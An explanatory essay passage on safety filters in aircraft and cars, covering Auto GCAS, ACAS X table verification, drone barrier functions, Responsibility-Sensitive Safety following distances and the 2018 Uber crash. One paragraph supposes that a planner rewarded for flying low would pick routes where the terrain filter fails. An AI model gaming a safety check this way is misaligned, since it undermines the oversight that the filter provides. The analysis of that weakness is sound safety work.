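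Auto GCAS saved two pilots in its first four months of service and four by mid-2016. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) later counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of its Israeli division gave the same numbers as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The US Navy is also about to install it on two of its jets (Aviation Week, 2026).

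A crash in April 2018 shows how little time such a system has. An F-16 pilot with the Thunderbirds, the U.S. Air Force's display team, lost consciousness at the start of a steep descent. According to the Air Force accident report, the aircraft was about 3,500 feet above the ground when his control inputs stopped. About two seconds later, it fell below 2,300 feet, the minimum height for a safe recovery at that dive angle. The pilot pulled back on the stick at 406 feet, one second before impact.

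The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS. In a statement quoted in the forum thread *Nellis F-16 Thunderbird crash*, which ClearedHot started in 2018, the Air Force promised to install it on the team's jets that November. Forum members doubted that it suited pilots who fly a few feet apart, since an automatic pull-up could send one aircraft into another.

Other aircraft are the main thing the filter's model leaves out. AFRL attributes about 24 percent of F-16 losses to midair collisions, and Burns acknowledged that the pull-up could cause one. Her team built a companion system in which aircraft exchange data and agree on a recovery, choosing from nine maneuvers. Flight tests of the combined system succeeded in 2017, but AFRL wrote that the system still lacked a data link suitable for regular service.

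The saves are good evidence that Auto GCAS works for pilots who are unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Kevin Price, an AFRL specialist, considers ground collisions "essentially solved" for the US Air Force F-16s that first received it. But these pilots did not choose their dives according to whether the filter would accept them, and they had every reason to avoid the ground. A planner rewarded for flying low, with no penalty for crashing, would favor routes over hills that are higher than the map shows. Even thousands of saves would be little evidence of how often the filter would fail with such a planner.

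### Advice in a midair encounter

ACAS X, a collision avoidance system developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. In the version for large aircraft, pilots normally carry out the advice themselves, so the filter must model the pilot as well as the aircraft.

Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reduced the encounter to five quantities: the difference in height, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the aircraft are close horizontally, and the advice already in force. In their model, the vertical speeds vary at random, and each second the pilot has a fixed chance of starting to follow the advice. A computer works backward from the moment of closest approach to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each state, and stores the results in a table. A near collision,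 meaning less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a very large penalty. Alerts also carry a small penalty, which keeps unnecessary advice rare.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, 15 seconds from meeting, and one pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. If the pilot responds after 5 seconds and accelerates upward at a quarter of *g*, the aircraft gains about 210 feet before they meet. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to respond, it gains only 86 feet, which counts as a near collision. A table that minimizes the average penalty weights slow responses by their probability, so it can allow a risk that a worst-case bound would rule out.

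In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues checked a version of the table against a different model, which assumes that the pilot always follows the advice with at least a stated acceleration and that the other aircraft holds its course. They gave a computer-checked proof of which advice is safe in which states of this model. When they compared the results with the table, they found states where its advice could lead to a near collision although other advice would have avoided one. Such disagreements identify cases that the average cost had hidden and that developers can examine one by one. They don't show that a collision is likely, because the state may be rare and the table may correct its advice a second later. The proof doesn't cover encounters in which the other aircraft changes its vertical speed.

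A simplified maneuver can also make a collision filter intervene when it shouldn't. *Model Free Barrier Functions via Implicit Evading Maneuvers* (Squires, Konda and colleagues, 2021) simulates two drones with a barrier function based on a fixed evasive maneuver. The function is the smallest future separation if both drones perform that maneuver, minus the required distance. If the maneuver is to fly straight, two drones heading toward each other count as unsafe however far apart they are, even when they have plenty of time to turn.

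If the maneuver is a constant turn, the filter can reduce the separation. In one example, two drones would have passed each other at many times the required distance without the filter. But their turning circles would have overlapped, so the filter diverted both to pass on the other side. This kept the guarantee but left them barely the required distance apart.

Squires and colleagues note that a hostile pilot could exploit the straight-line version by pointing an aircraft so that the filter pushes another one off its route. The pilot would need only a rough idea of how the filter works. Years of encounters between cooperative pilots would give little warning of this weakness.

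### Emergency braking and following distance

The simplest filter on the road is automatic emergency braking, which uses a sensor such as radar and a basic model of the car's motion. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that engineers can give strong assurance for it within a narrow setting, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. A guard for a self-driving car can cover more situations, but it usually checks actions against a learned perception system's model of the road. If that model is wrong, the guard may approve a dangerous action even when its own software is correct.

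They also list the drawbacks of the simple filter. It may brake hard when the main system was already planning to steer around the obstacle, or when slowing earlier would have been enough, and hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. They therefore suggest a middle layer with a separate learned model. If the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the middle layer could treat the object as a possible hazard and have the car change lanes before the emergency brakes act. They expect the two models to fail somewhat independently, but note that engineers find it hard to show how much this diversity helps in any particular case.

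Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, is a broader check on a car's planner. One rule sets the minimum following distance as

*v*ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *w*²/2*B*

Here *v* is the car's speed and *w* is the speed of the car in front. During a response time ρ, the car may accelerate at up to *a*, and then it brakes at no less than *b*. The car in front brakes at no more than *B*. With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², the distance is 22 m if *b* is 6 m/s² and 40 m if *b* is 4 m/s². If the designer assumes 6 m/s² but the road allows only 4 m/s², the distance is 18 m too short. If the assumed rates hold and the measurements are right, the distance is enough for any planner, including one that tries to get as close as possible.

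The worst known failure involving such layers came from wrong perception and a disabled filter. In March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, losing the history of her movement each time. Uber's developers had added a one-second delay before hard braking because they worried about false alarms. They had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever their own system was driving. Volvo, the car's maker, later ran simulations in which the factory system prevented the collision in most variations of the pedestrian's path.
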